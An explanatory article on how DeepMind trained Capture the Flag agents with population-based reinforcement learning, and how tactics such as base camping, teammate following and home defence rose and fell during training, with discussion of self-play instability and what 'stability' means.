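# How tactics emerged and faded during the training of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents

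## Capture the Flag, self-play and what "stability" can mean

In 2018 DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, reported training 30 computer players, or agents, to play the team game Capture the Flag in a modified version of the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. The agents started with no knowledge of the game and eventually won more often than people with experience of such games. The journal *Science* published the work in 2019.

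In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) also looked at how the agents played at successive points in a training run of about 450,000 games. They picked out three tactics whose frequency changed a good deal. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Waiting in the opponents' base appeared early, and defending the home base came back late. Meanwhile the agents kept getting stronger, at least by their Elo rating, a single number per player used to predict the probability of winning a match.

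When agents practise a tactic heavily and then drop it, they may have improved enough not to need it, or they may have lost the skill. Researchers who train agents by competition have long had reason to worry about the second possibility.

### The game

Two teams of two play for five minutes, and the team with more captures wins. To score a capture, a player touches the flag at the opposing team's base to pick it up, carries it home and runs into its own team's flag. The capture counts only if that flag is at home, so a player whose team's flag has been taken cannot score until it comes back.

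Each player carries a disc gadget for tagging opponents. A tagged player respawns at their base after a delay, though apparently not always, since the game events that Jaderberg and colleagues logged include a player being "tagged without respawning". A flag carrier who is sent back to base drops the flag on the spot. A player from the flag's own team can then touch it to return it to base at once, while a player from the other team can pick it up and continue towards a capture.

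All three tactics make sense under these rules. A player who follows a flag-carrying teammate can tag pursuers or recover a dropped flag. One who waits in the opponents' base is already there when their flag reappears, and one who stays at home protects both the flag and the team's chance to score. With only two players a side, though, a player who spends time on one of these jobs has less time for the others.

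The map changed from game to game. For indoor games, a program placed rooms of random size, joined them with maze-like corridors and made one half of the map a rotated copy of the other, so that the layout favoured neither team. For outdoor games, the researchers generated 1,000 hilly landscapes in advance and kept ten of them for evaluation. Memorising a layout was therefore of little use. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's post on the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) say the maps changed so that the agents would have to learn general strategies.

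### Learning from rewards

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score, where nobody shows the learner the right move. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) describes a loop in which the agent perceives the state of its environment and acts, the environment passes into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the change. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed into actions. In the DeepMind agents, the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs an action 15 times a second, or 4,500 times in a game.

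Learning consists in adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected return,

R = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards, E is the average over everything that chance may bring, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. DeepMind set γ at 0.99. At 15 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away then weighs a little over a fifth as much as an immediate one.

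When a single agent learns in a world with fixed rules, some standard algorithms provably find a best policy under certain conditions, and an agent that has found one has no reason to change it. Most of these guarantees no longer hold when the other players are also learning. Buşoniu and colleagues call this a "moving-target learning problem" because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of all the others and changes whenever theirs do.

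Waiting in the opponents' base might work well because the opponents leave it empty. As more agents did this, guarding the base would become worthwhile, and once opponents guarded it, waiting there would work less well. The best way to play would therefore change even though the rules of the game stayed the same.

### Self-play and what it takes for granted

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of its own policy, which are the most convenient opponents to find. In a team game, its teammates are copies too. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the company's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, traces the method from TD-Gammon, IBM's 1992 backgammon program, to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

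Much of the appeal of self-play is that it matches opponents in strength. An agent beats a far weaker opponent almost whatever it does, so a small change in its policy makes no difference to the result and the agent learns nothing. A copy of the agent is never far weaker and improves at the same pace, so the agent faces harder opponents as it gets better.

There is a hidden assumption in this, and Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, state it exactly. Write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w, with a positive value for a win and a negative one for a loss. The game is transitive if every player has a strength f such that

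φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In such a game, a single number measures each player's strength, and the stronger player wins. If each new version of an agent beats the one before it, it also beats every earlier version. Elo ratings use a similar model, in which the difference between two ratings determines the probability of a win. Self-play checks only that the new version beats the previous one, and relies on transitivity to infer that it beats the earlier ones.

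### Cycling and forgetting

Many games are non-transitive, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. Each row of the table gives the result for the player who makes that choice.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

No set of strengths fits this table, because paper would have to be stronger than rock, scissors stronger than paper, and rock stronger than scissors. Every row also adds up to zero, because each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other.

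An agent learning rock-paper-scissors by self-play might start with a policy that always plays rock. The next version switches to paper, which beats rock, and later versions switch to scissors and then back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor, as self-play requires, but after three rounds the agent is where it began. This is strategy cycling, which DeepMind describes as the agent "chasing its tail". Training returns to earlier strategies because each new one beats only the last.

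Forgetting is a related fault, in which an agent loses an ability it once had, such as beating a particular earlier opponent. The version that played paper could beat rock, but its successor, which plays scissors, loses to rock. Forgetting can happen without a full cycle. In a more complex game, an agent may start losing to one old opponent while it improves against most others, and never return to its original strategy.

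Capture the Flag has features that make cycles plausible. Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise where players move simultaneously or have imperfect information, as in poker and StarCraft. Capture the Flag players act at the same time, and each sees only its own view of the map. But few games are purely cyclic. Most presumably have some skills that help against every opponent, such as accurate tagging in Capture the Flag, and it is an open question how much of the game depends on such skills.

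Reports of practical problems with self-play predate the DeepMind work. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a 2016 paper by Heinrich and Silver as observing that training only against the most recent version of oneself can lead to instabilities. This point is now standard. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes plain self-play as effective in transitive games but liable to cycle in others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives a similar account, in which agents forget how to play against their earlier selves.

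Training agents against their current selves is risky, but it does not always give worse results. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents trained this way did slightly better than agents trained against saved earlier versions. With one common learning algorithm, they scored 43.5 per cent against a fixed test strategy, compared with 40.6 per cent for the others. The training budget was small, and the paper acknowledges that older opponents might make an agent more robust over a longer run.

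### Three questions about stability

"Stable" can mean several things in this kind of training, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the Capture the Flag results comes from confusing these meanings.

Stability can mean that training keeps improving the agent without collapsing. *SkyNet* (2026) describes a planning program for games with hidden information whose training was at first unstable in this sense. With only four games of self-play per round of training, the program's win rate swung between 0.25 and 0.875 from one test to another. The swings stopped after the developers raised the number of games to 32, added a pool of opponents and put the program's simulations on a schedule. They made these changes together, so the result does not show how much the pool contributed.

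Stability can also mean that an agent settles on one way of playing. Buşoniu and colleagues define it similarly, as essentially convergence to a stationary policy, one that no longer changes over time. They contrast it with adaptation, which means that an agent's performance holds up or improves while the other agents change. They consider both desirable. A settled agent is easier to analyse and gives the other learners a steadier target, while an agent that cannot adapt is vulnerable to changes in how the others play. No agent can fully have both, because adapting means changing. The disappearance of a tactic is therefore instability in this sense, but it is not obviously a defect.

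Stability can also mean that the agent can still beat the opponents it used to beat. The direct test is to save old copies of the agent and have the new one play them. A count of tactics doesn't measure this, and a rising average rating is not conclusive, because the average can rise while the agent gets worse against a particular opponent.

The answers to these questions can differ. In a transitive game, an agent could change its tactics every week and still beat all its former selves, whereas the rock-paper-scissors learner loses to a former self because it changes tactics. An agent might also keep its tactics in constant proportion but stop guarding against a weakness that an old opponent could exploit. Each question needs its own evidence, so the sections below cover them one at a time.

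### The case for a population in 2018

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that self-play methods "can be unstable", but did not say which of these they meant. They also objected that basic self-play does not allow many agents to train at once, which they needed in order to work at scale. To address both problems, they trained 30 different agents in parallel and had them play with and against each other. The diversity of players was meant to stabilise training, an idea for which they cited Rosin and Belew's 1997 work on competitive coevolution, in which rival populations evolve against each other.

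An agent that plays only with and against copies of itself can do well with a trick that works against one style of play. If its teammates and opponents have learned different things, the trick fails more often and a broadly sound policy does better. The researchers wanted varied teammates as much as varied opponents, because they wanted agents that could join any team. They also made games between players of similar skill more likely, which kept the outcome uncertain enough to learn from.

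The scheme does not fully guard against forgetting, because the players in each training game came only from the 30 agents as they stood at that moment. An agent late in training did not face saved copies from the first 100,000 games, so if the whole group had dropped a tactic, no agent could still practise against it. Variety among the current players is a reasonable defence against a narrow policy, but it does not ensure that an agent can still handle earlier versions of its opponents.

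Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that their framework should be suitable for "scalable and stable learning" in many multi-agent systems, but in the same closing passage they listed the difficulty of maintaining diversity in the population as a limitation.

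## How the agents were trained, 2017–2018

The 30 agents provided varied teammates and opponents for one another, and also let DeepMind tune the learning process during training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) had introduced the tuning method a year earlier and tested it on mazes, arcade games, StarCraft II exercises, machine translation and image generation.

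### Population-based training

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. People must also choose settings for the training itself, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A poor choice can ruin a run, and the best value often changes during training. Researchers usually trained many networks at the same time with different settings and kept the best, which wasted computation on poor settings. Otherwise, they trained networks one after another and used each result to choose the next settings, which was slow.

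Population-based training (PBT) starts like the parallel search, with many networks and random settings, but lets the networks borrow from each other during the run. Each network goes through the same cycle:

1. It trains for a while by its ordinary learning rule.
2. The system measures its performance on whatever the researchers actually care about.
3. If it is doing badly, it copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a better network.
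4. It changes the copied hyperparameters slightly and goes back to training.

In one version for game-playing agents, any agent in the bottom fifth of the population copied a random agent from the top fifth and then multiplied each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8.

A toy problem in the 2017 paper shows why this can help. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when a and b are both zero, but the learner can only maximise a substitute, 1.2 − (h₀a² + h₁b²), where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. Two learners start with a and b at 0.9. One has h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0, so it corrects a and ignores b, and the other does the reverse. Trained separately, each ends with a true score of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copies the stronger every four steps and slightly changes its hyperparameters, they reach the maximum, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

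On 15 maze and navigation tasks, the best agent's score averaged 106 per cent of human performance with PBT, up from 93 per cent when the same number of agents trained with random hyperparameters and no copying. The gain was larger on four Atari games (from 147 to 181 per cent) and smaller on StarCraft II exercises (from 36 to 39 per cent). Copying only parameters or only hyperparameters helped less than copying both. Jaderberg and colleagues also reused the final hyperparameters from a PBT run from the start of a new run. This worked less well than full PBT, so part of the benefit came from changing the hyperparameters during training.

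Populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results. The 2017 paper attributes this to PBT being "greedy". It favours whatever scores best at the moment, so it can get stuck if the population has too little variety. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains, and the Capture the Flag population had 30 agents.

When PBT is used on an Atari game, a score means the same thing throughout training. In Capture the Flag, an agent's score depends on how it does against the other 29 agents, which are also changing, so PBT selects the agents that do best in the current population.

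### Two objectives

The researchers wanted agents that win, but the result of a game is hard to learn from directly because each player gets only one result for thousands of actions. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on the result alone, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, it learned nothing. The discount factor can't have helped, since at DeepMind's setting, an agent one minute from the end of a game would discount the final reward to about a ten-thousandth of its value.

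The agents therefore needed more frequent rewards, and the game offers a source of them in its points for events such as picking up a flag. The full DeepMind agent, which the researchers named FTW for "For The Win", converts these game points into an internal reward. At each step t,

rₜ = w(ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the game-point signal and w is a table with one weight for each kind of event. Each agent has its own table, and its policy learns to raise

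J_inner = E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

which is the expected return, counted in internal rewards. The average runs over the maps and over the teammates and opponents the agent may get. This is the inner loop, and it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The outer loop is PBT. It adjusts the reward weights w and the hyperparameters φ to raise

J_outer(w, φ) = E[P(the agent's team wins)]

where the agent plays with the policy that the inner loop has produced under w and φ. Winning corresponds to the true score in the toy problem, and the internal reward corresponds to the substitute. An agent with a very large weight on picking up flags could do splendidly by J_inner while losing most of its matches. The inner loop would not correct this, because the agent would be learning exactly what its rewards asked for. The outer loop would, by overwriting the agent with a more successful one.

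The moving-target problem affects the outer loop as well as the inner one, because weights that produce winners in one population may produce losers in another. Neither objective measures play against a fixed standard.

Training used 1,920 copies of the game running in parallel. An agent received each frame as a picture of 84 by 84 pixels and chose among 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, moving, jumping and tagging. Every 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play, the game sent a record of what each player had seen, done and received to the learning process for that player's policy. The process updated the network once it had 32 such records. A correction called V-trace allowed for any small changes in the policy since the games had produced the records. The agents also trained on side tasks, such as predicting upcoming rewards, to help the network interpret the pixels.

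According to the 2018 paper, training lasted two billion steps, or about 450,000 games. Each game was 4,500 steps long, so these figures appear to describe a single agent's experience. With 30 agents and four in each game, the whole population would have played about 3.4 million games.

### Thirteen events and their weights

The game has 13 kinds of event. Some agents in DeepMind's comparisons used the default Quake III Arena points for these events as fixed reward weights. The FTW agents started with their own weights, whose signs depended on whether each event was good or bad for the team.

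| Event | Quake default weight | Sign of the FTW agent's starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| I am tagged with the flag | 0 | − |
| I am tagged without the flag | 0 | − |
| I captured the flag | 6 | + |
| I picked up the flag | 1 | + |
| I returned the flag | 1 | + |
| Teammate captured the flag | 5 | + |
| Teammate picked up the flag | 0 | + |
| Teammate returned the flag | 0 | + |
| I tagged an opponent with the flag | 2 | + |
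| I tagged an opponent without the flag | 1 | + |
| Opponents captured the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents picked up the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents returned the flag | 0 | − |

The default points include no penalties, so an agent that learns from them gains by tagging a flag carrier or returning a flag but loses nothing directly when the other team scores. The FTW agents were penalized from the start for conceding a capture, which gave them a more direct reason to defend.

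The size of the starting weights was random. For event i, the formula is

wᵢ = ε · pᵢ

where pᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the table, and ε is a random factor between 0.1 and 10, with values below 1 as likely as values above it. It matters a good deal whether each agent drew one such factor or 13 of them. Jaderberg and colleagues write that they sampled the weights independently for each agent, and ε has no event number attached to it, unlike w and p. One factor per agent is therefore the likelier reading, although the text does not state it outright.

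On this reading, an agent that drew 2 would start with +2 for every good event and −2 for every bad one. For all 30 agents, picking up the flag would be worth as much as capturing it, and only the overall scale of the rewards would differ. Scale does not change which policy earns the most reward, but it changes how much the rewards count relative to other terms in the learning rule, such as a bonus for keeping actions varied. If each agent instead drew 13 separate factors, a pickup could have been worth 100 times as much as a capture to one agent and a hundredth as much to another.

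If each agent had one factor, all the agents began with the same relative weights for events. Any later shift in those weights, such as the growing penalty for conceding captures, must then have come from changes made during the run.

In DeepMind's 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agents learned "all from a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team had won. That describes the outer loop well, but the designers also chose the list of events and decided which to reward and which to penalize. PBT changed a weight by a fifth of its value at a time, so it could make the penalty for being tagged very small, for example, but could never turn a penalty into a reward or the reverse.

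### Ratings for teams

To select winners, PBT needs an estimate of how good each agent is. Elo ratings were designed for chess, where one player meets another, so Jaderberg and colleagues extended them to teams by assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. The probability that the blue team beats the red team is then

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the total rating of the blue players minus the total rating of the red players. Given a set of results, the researchers looked for the ratings that made those results most likely, with a draw counting as half a win. Only differences matter in the formula, so they usually fixed one of Quake's scripted players at 1,000 to give the scale a reference point.

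When PBT compares two agents, it imagines a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. If the first agent's rating is d points higher, the team difference is 2d. For a win probability of 70 per cent, the formula requires

10^(−2d/400) = 0.3/0.7

which gives a d of about 74 points. In one-against-one chess, the same probability would take a gap of about 147 points. A modest lead per player thus becomes a fairly large advantage for the pair.

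The imagined match never takes place in training, because the four players in each game are four different members of the population. The 70 per cent is a prediction made by adding up individual skill ratings, which doesn't account for how well two agents play together. Two agents that both tend to stay at their home base, for example, might make a poor pair even if each does well alongside an attacker.

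### Who played with whom

For each training game, the system first picked a map and then one agent at random. It chose the other three from the remaining 29, with a preference for agents of similar strength. If P is the first agent's estimated chance of beating a given candidate, the probability of choosing that candidate is proportional to

exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6.

If the first agent would beat a candidate 80 per cent of the time, the squared difference is 0.3² = 0.09, and 2σ² is 1/18, so the exponent is −1.62 and the result is 0.20. The result for an equal opponent is 1, so the system chooses the weaker candidate about a fifth as often as an equal. It chooses a candidate that would beat the first agent 80 per cent of the time just as rarely, because the formula depends only on the size of the difference. The rating gaps in the table assume teams of two copies, as in the PBT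 comparison.

| Chance of beating the candidate | Rating gap per player | How often the system picks it, relative to an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 74 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 120 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 191 | 0.06 |

The system then split the four agents into two teams at random. Matchmaking therefore determined an agent's teammate as well as its opponents, and the teammate was usually about as skilled as the agent. Unlike in self-play, an agent never played alongside its own current policy, although its teammate could be an agent that had recently copied it.

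### Copying and mutation

From time to time, PBT compared each agent with another member of the population. If the difference in strength was large enough, the losing agent copied the winner's policy, reward weights and hyperparameters. The 2018 paper words this condition oddly, saying that the losing agent copied the better one if "the estimated win probability of an agent was found to be less than 70%". Taken literally, this is always true, because at least one agent in any pair has a win probability of 50 per cent or less. Every comparison would then end in copying, even between agents of almost equal strength.

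More plausibly, the weaker agent copied when the stronger one's chance of winning reached 70 per cent, which corresponds to the gap of 74 points per player. This is an inference from the purpose of such a threshold. Copying between near-equals would have wiped out distinct policies in the population much faster than copying only after a clear defeat.

After copying, each reward weight and almost every hyperparameter the agent had inherited had a 5 per cent chance of changing, by 20 per cent up or down. The 2017 version, by contrast, changed every hyperparameter each time. With 13 reward weights, about half of all copies would have kept every weight unchanged. The agent then played 1,000 games before it could explore new settings again, which gave the policy time to adapt to any change.

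Reward weights could therefore move only slowly. Doubling a weight takes about four upward changes, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07, and halving it takes about three downward ones. An agent could explore at most about 450 times in 450,000 games, which would change a given weight about 22 times. The actual number of changes was presumably lower, because an agent explored only after losing a comparison. A weight that doubled had probably risen through several rounds of copying, though with so few changes, luck may also have contributed.

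Policies could spread much faster, because an agent that copied another acquired all its habits at once, including any preference for following teammates or waiting in the opponents' base. A tactic could become common because many agents had learned it, or because one successful agent that used it had many descendants. DeepMind's post includes a family tree of the agents, with their ratings as they trained and copied each other.

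### No opponents from the past

The 2018 paper mentions no archive of earlier agents for the population to train against. DeepMind did save copies of agents, called snapshots, at particular points in training and used them in evaluation matches to measure progress. The agents did not learn from those matches.

PBT also removed some old tactics that might otherwise have survived. Without copying, a slow learner may keep using an outdated tactic for a long time, which gives the other agents a reason to remember how to counter it. Under PBT, such an agent tends to lose its comparisons and is then replaced with a copy of a stronger one. Anything it did differently is lost unless another agent does the same.

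To guard against forgetting, the system would have needed both an archive of old snapshots and a different way of choosing from it, because the matchmaking formula favours opponents of equal strength. A current agent that could beat an early one 90 per cent of the time would meet it about one-eighteenth as often as it met an agent of its own strength. An agent that had started to lose to an old tactic would therefore rarely face it, since the rating of the agent using that tactic would still be low.

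### Two networks at two speeds

The FTW agent's policy also has what Jaderberg and colleagues call a temporal hierarchy. It consists of two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next. The fast network updates at every step and the slow one every τ steps, where τ started between 5 and 20, equivalent to between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds.

The networks share a description of the situation in the form of a random variable z, from which the agent chooses its actions. The slow network gives a prediction, P, of how z will be distributed over the next interval. The fast network gives its own distribution, Q, which takes in what the agent has just seen. The agent then learns to raise

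E[R] − KL(Q‖P)

where R is the return and KL measures how far Q departs from P. The fast network can react to an opponent who comes round a corner, but it pays a price for departing from what the slow network predicted. This encourages sequences of actions that hang together for longer than a single step. PBT tuned the size of the penalty as well as τ. The two networks also had access to a shared external memory, in which the agent could store and look up earlier experience in the game.

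The researchers observed opponent base camping only in agents with the temporal hierarchy. This may be because a player who waits for a flag to reappear has to stick with a plan while little happens.

### The versions with parts removed

Jaderberg and colleagues used ablation, training simpler versions of the agent to find out what each component contributed. They did this separately for indoor and outdoor maps. Each version after the first adds something to the previous one.

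The last column gives results from a side test called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had to carry as many flags as they could on indoor maps they had not seen. The researchers ran 10,000 matches with agents that had never trained on this task.

| Version | Players in training | Reward | Recurrent network | Flags per fetch match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
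| Self-play | Four copies of one policy | Result of the game only | One speed | Not reported |
| Self-play with reward shaping | Four copies of one policy | Quake default points | One speed | 9 |
| PBT with reward shaping | Four members of the population | Quake default points | One speed | 14 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | Four members of the population | Internal rewards evolved by PBT | One speed | 23 |
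| FTW | Four members of the population | Internal rewards evolved by PBT | Two speeds | 37 |

The agent with evolved rewards but no temporal hierarchy already did considerably better than Quake's scripted players, which captured 14 flags. Adding the temporal hierarchy produced the largest single gain. Fetch has no opponents to tag or guard against, so these figures measure how well two agents find their way and share the work, and are of little use for judging defence.

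The one-speed agents used a standard recurrent network in place of the whole two-speed unit. They also appear to have lacked the external memory, so some of the difference between 23 and 37 flags may be due to that memory.

The step from self-play to the population matters most for the question of stability, and it changes three things at once. The agent gets varied teammates and opponents, it can copy a stronger agent, and PBT tunes its hyperparameters during training. Any of these could account for the improvement from 9 to 14 flags. To isolate the effect of varied teammates and opponents, the researchers would have needed a population that played together without copying or tuning, but they list no such version. They also list none that trained against saved opponents, so the ablations cannot show whether doing so would have kept older tactics in use.

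## How the tactics were counted, and how they rose and fell

The agents learned to camp, follow and defend without being taught, and the game has no built-in count of how often they do. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore recorded games, cut the recordings into short clips and grouped similar clips with an unsupervised method, meaning that nobody labelled the clips first. They took the idea from research on mice, which breaks an animal's movement into short recurring units. Each of the three tactics is one of the resulting groups, so its curve depends on how the researchers grouped the clips.

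### From recordings to clusters

Each clip lasts two seconds, or 30 of the agent's steps, so a five-minute game yields 150 clips per player. For every step, the researchers took 56 yes-or-no features from the game engine, all from one player's point of view.

| What the features cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the other three players is near | 3 |
| Whether each team's base and flag is near | 4 |
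| Captures, drops, pick-ups and returns of a flag by the player, the teammate or an opponent | 12 |
| Tags made or suffered by the player, with or without a respawn | 4 |
| The kind of room the player is in (home base, opponents' base, corridor or empty room) | 4 |
| Which other players are in view | 5 |
| Which other players are in the same room | 5 |
| Which bases are in view | 4 |
| Where each flag is, who holds it and whether it is in view | 13 |
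| Whether the player is waiting to respawn | 2 |

Tactics show up as combinations of these features rather than as features of their own. Camping, for example, would be a combination in which the player stays in the opponents' base for the whole clip while the opponents' flag is away. The features describe the state of the game and do not depend on the player's neural network, so the same method works for human players.

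A clip therefore consists of 30 × 56 = 1,680 yes-or-no values. Comparing clips value by value would work badly, because if one player enters a base 10 steps into a clip and another does so after 15, the clips differ in many places even though the players are doing the same thing.

To get around this, the researchers first compressed each clip with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn together. The encoder reads the 30 steps in order and turns them into a code of 128 numbers. The decoder sees only the code and tries to reproduce the clip. For each of the 128 numbers, the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. In its standard form, the training raises

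E[log p(clip | z)] − KL(q(z | clip) ‖ p(z))

where z is the code, q is the range of codes the encoder gives for the clip, and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the clip. The second is a penalty, and KL is the same measure of departure that appears in the FTW agent's two-speed network. It keeps the codes from scattering too widely. Since the decoder has to cope with random draws, codes that lie close together come to represent similar clips, and the next step relies on this.

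The researchers then took 400,000 clips, computed the mean code of each and fitted a Gaussian mixture model. This treats the codes as points in a space of 128 dimensions and assumes that they come from a number of bell-shaped clouds, here 32:

density of codes at m = Σₖ πₖ N(m; μₖ, σₖ²), for k = 1 to 32

Cloud k has a centre μₖ, a width σₖ along each of the 128 axes, and a share πₖ of all the clips. Fitting adjusts these values until the clouds account for the points as well as possible. Each clip then belongs to the cloud most likely to have produced it.

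This process numbers the clusters but doesn't name them. Jaderberg and colleagues gave them names such as "opponent base camping", "teammate following", "respawning" and "empty room navigation". They call the clusters interpretable, but they don't describe a naming procedure, such as having several people label the same clips independently. The names are also not entirely consistent. In the main text, they describe the tactic that faded as following "a flag-carrying teammate", but in the caption to the curves they call it only "teammate following", which might include following a teammate who isn't carrying a flag.

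A behavioural fingerprint is the share of clips in each of the 32 clusters. A cluster with 5 per cent of the clips takes up about 15 seconds of a five-minute game. Because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, one tactic can become rarer only if something else becomes more common.

The researchers pooled all the agents' clips before clustering them, so each cluster represents the same kind of play for an early agent as for a late one. If they had clustered each agent's clips separately, "following" at 100,000 games and "following" at 400,000 games might have been different kinds of play.

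### Two copies against two scripted players

The clips came from games recorded separately from training. For each agent they analysed, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games in which two copies of the agent played against two of Quake's scripted players, set to Bot 3, the middle of five difficulty levels. Bot 3's settings for aim and attack skill are 0.5, compared with 1 for the two highest levels. The scripted players have access to the whole state of the game and the layout of the map, but they don't learn, so agents from early and late in training faced the same opponents.

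The curves are easier to interpret because the rules of the Bot 3 opponents never change. A fall in camping against them must therefore come from a change in the agent's own policy, including the copy of it that plays as its teammate. In training matches, an agent might also camp less because the other agents had started to guard their bases.

However, the curves do not show how often the agents used a tactic against one another. An agent can learn to camp against opponents who leave their base empty and to stay at home against opponents who attack in pairs, so one that stops camping against Bot 3 may still camp against other agents. The teammate, a copy of the agent, was also unlike those it had in training, and a tactic such as following depends heavily on what the teammate does.

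A change in policy can also alter the count indirectly, by changing the situations that arise in a game. The frequency of a tactic is

P(tactic) = Σₛ P(s) · P(tactic | s)

where P(s) is the share of time spent in situation s, and P(tactic | s) is how often the agent uses the tactic in that situation. Suppose an agent follows its teammate half the time whenever the teammate has the flag. If teammates carry the flag for 20 per cent of the game, following takes up 10 per cent of play. If the teammates later find faster routes home and carry the flag for only 10 per cent of the game, following drops to 5 per cent, although the agent responds to a flag carrier exactly as before.

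The figures are invented, but the problem applies in practice, because by the end of training an FTW team was winning almost all its games against a Bot 3 team. As games became one-sided, some situations that call for defence or escort presumably became rarer, while others, such as having a flag to carry home, may have become more common. The researchers had the flag's status at every step and could have counted each tactic within each situation, but their published curves show only the totals.

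### Early in training

Jaderberg and colleagues divide the run of 450,000 games into three phases and plot the tactics alongside several other measurements. They report that the agent discovered opponent base camping early. At this stage, the agent also had a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag, which a camping agent waits to do.

The researchers also measured what the agent represented about the game. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game's state, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, making 200 questions in total. For each one, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the activity of the agent's recurrent networks, using 4.5 million game situations.

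Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random situation where the answer is yes above a random situation where the answer is no. Guessing gives 50 per cent. When the question was whether both flags were on the ground away from their bases, the classifier scored 91 per cent for the FTW agent and 70 per cent for the self-play baseline. The agents weren't trained to answer these questions, so they must have picked up any information the classifiers found while learning to play.

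Information about the agent's own base appeared first in the agent's network, then information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging and the teammate's situation came later. This order is compatible with the order of the tactics, since a camper mainly needs to know about the opponents' base and flag, while a follower has to keep track of its teammate. The match is loose, though, because by 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through training, the network already held information about whether the teammate had the flag, spread over many artificial neurons.

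### The middle of the run

Teammate following then became very prominent. Jaderberg and colleagues say it peaked midway through training, but they don't say in their text how many games the agents had played by then.

The agents' ratings passed those of human players in the same part of the run. The researchers had 40 people with experience of first-person games play in tournaments, and classed the best 20 per cent as "strong" and the rest as "average". In DeepMind's 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues plot the FTW agents' rating passing the average human level at around 100,000 games and the strong human level at around 180,000. The rating of the self-play agent with Quake's default points levelled off below the strong human level, and a player acting at random had a rating of about 500.

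By around 200,000 games, the activity of a single neuron indicated whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag. The researchers counted a neuron as indicating a situation if a single cut-off on its activity classified more than 97 per cent of steps correctly over 100 games against Bot 3. This standard is easy to meet for rare situations, because a classifier that always outputs "no" would also be correct most of the time.

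### Late in training

In the last part of the run, teammate following mostly disappeared and home base defence became more common. According to the caption, defence "resurges", which implies that the agents had defended their base earlier and then did so less. Agents can apparently use a tactic less for a while without losing it permanently.

The trained FTW agent still followed its teammate at times, though the tactic had become rare. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate their clusters with three situations from a game the agent played: following a teammate, camping in the opponents' base and defending the home base. DeepMind's post also reports that trained agents have a neuron that responds when a teammate holds the flag. The agents therefore still had the information that a follower needs, though this does not prove that they could follow as effectively as before.

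The internal rewards also changed. The weight on picking up the flag fell from its high early level, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. The researchers describe the return of home defence as "in line with" the larger penalty, which links the two in time but leaves the cause open. The plot shows the *relative* size of each weight, so a weight could double on this scale partly because others shrank. The caption does not specify which of the two tagging events the tagging curve follows.

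The agent's use of its external memory developed throughout training. The researchers recorded where the agent had been when it stored the memories it later read most often, and compared these locations with random reads from places it had visited. This comparison kept places from seeming important only because the agent had spent a lot of time there. The favoured places changed considerably, and by 450,000 games the agent mostly recalled locations near its own base and just outside the opponents' base.

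In one example game on a new map, the trained agent at first recalled the path it had just taken. Later, in almost the same position, it recalled entering the opponents' base instead. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that remembering the entrances helps the agent find its way around unfamiliar maps.

At the end of training, the agents' rating was nearly 1,600. In a news report on the *Science* article, Wan (2019) gives ratings of 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. The agents' rating climbs steadily on DeepMind's graph, with no obvious setback as they switched tactics.

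The points to which the researchers attach a number of games are fewer than the smooth curves might suggest.

| Training games | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Information about whether the teammate has the flag, spread over many neurons |
| About 100,000 | Rating passes that of average human players |
| About 180,000 | Rating passes that of strong human players |
| About 200,000 | One neuron indicates whether the teammate has the flag |
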